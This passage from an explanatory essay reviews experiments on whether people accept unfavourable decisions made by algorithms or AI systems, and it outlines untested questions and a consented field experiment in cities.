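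*AI, Work & Governance*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a more favourable result. People in hypothetical studies expect workers to be less committed under an algorithmic manager, but in a field experiment on the same kind of platform, workers were no less committed and did not consider algorithmic managers less fair than human ones. The two studies disagree about whether working for an algorithm reduces effort, perhaps because they measured effort differently. But if people do exaggerate how much they would mind, hypothetical experiments such as Starke and Lünich's may overstate public hostility to decisions by AI.

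Even these studies are only loosely related to losing a public decision. A worker who doesn't get a better-paid task has lost to a manager's judgment of her suitability, and can look for another job. *Ruled by robots* (2024) comes closer to politics by studying people whose income a human or an algorithm redistributes. But the drivers would have lost to a system said to represent their whole town, and they would have to live with its decision every day.

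### What researchers have not tested

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured whether the losers comply when an AI system combines a community's preferences into a binding policy. This claim is limited to AI because residents of Aarau won and lost actual projects under the Method of Equal Shares, a fixed formula that needs no AI.

The experiments also leave the effect of repeated defeat unclear. Every participant in the American experiment lost three times in about an hour, so there was no comparison group that had lost only once. In the German experiment on explanations, everyone won half the time. If an algorithm always favours the same group, it could lose the goodwill that the Spanish losers showed, particularly once the people it disappoints begin to share their experiences. Alternatively, people might get used to it. The American and German experiments both ended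 far too early to show which would happen.

Researchers also have yet to test how losers react to the errors and substitutions that make AI systems different from a ballot count. Nobody seems to have told losers that a model had voted on their behalf, or measured whether they still accept a result after learning that software had recorded hundreds of people on the wrong side. The American display let people dispute the model's prediction of their views, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of that option. It is also unknown whether a working right of appeal would make losers more accepting or mainly encourage them to keep contesting the result.

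Experiments in cities that already let residents vote on local projects could fill some of these gaps. A city could randomly choose which districts decide by an ordinary vote and which use an AI system, publish how each method works, and count how many losers complain, appeal or take part again the following year. Residents would need to know about the experiment and agree to it in advance, so those most opposed to AI might refuse. The number who refused would be useful evidence, because an experiment that simply assigns people to an algorithm can't measure refusal.
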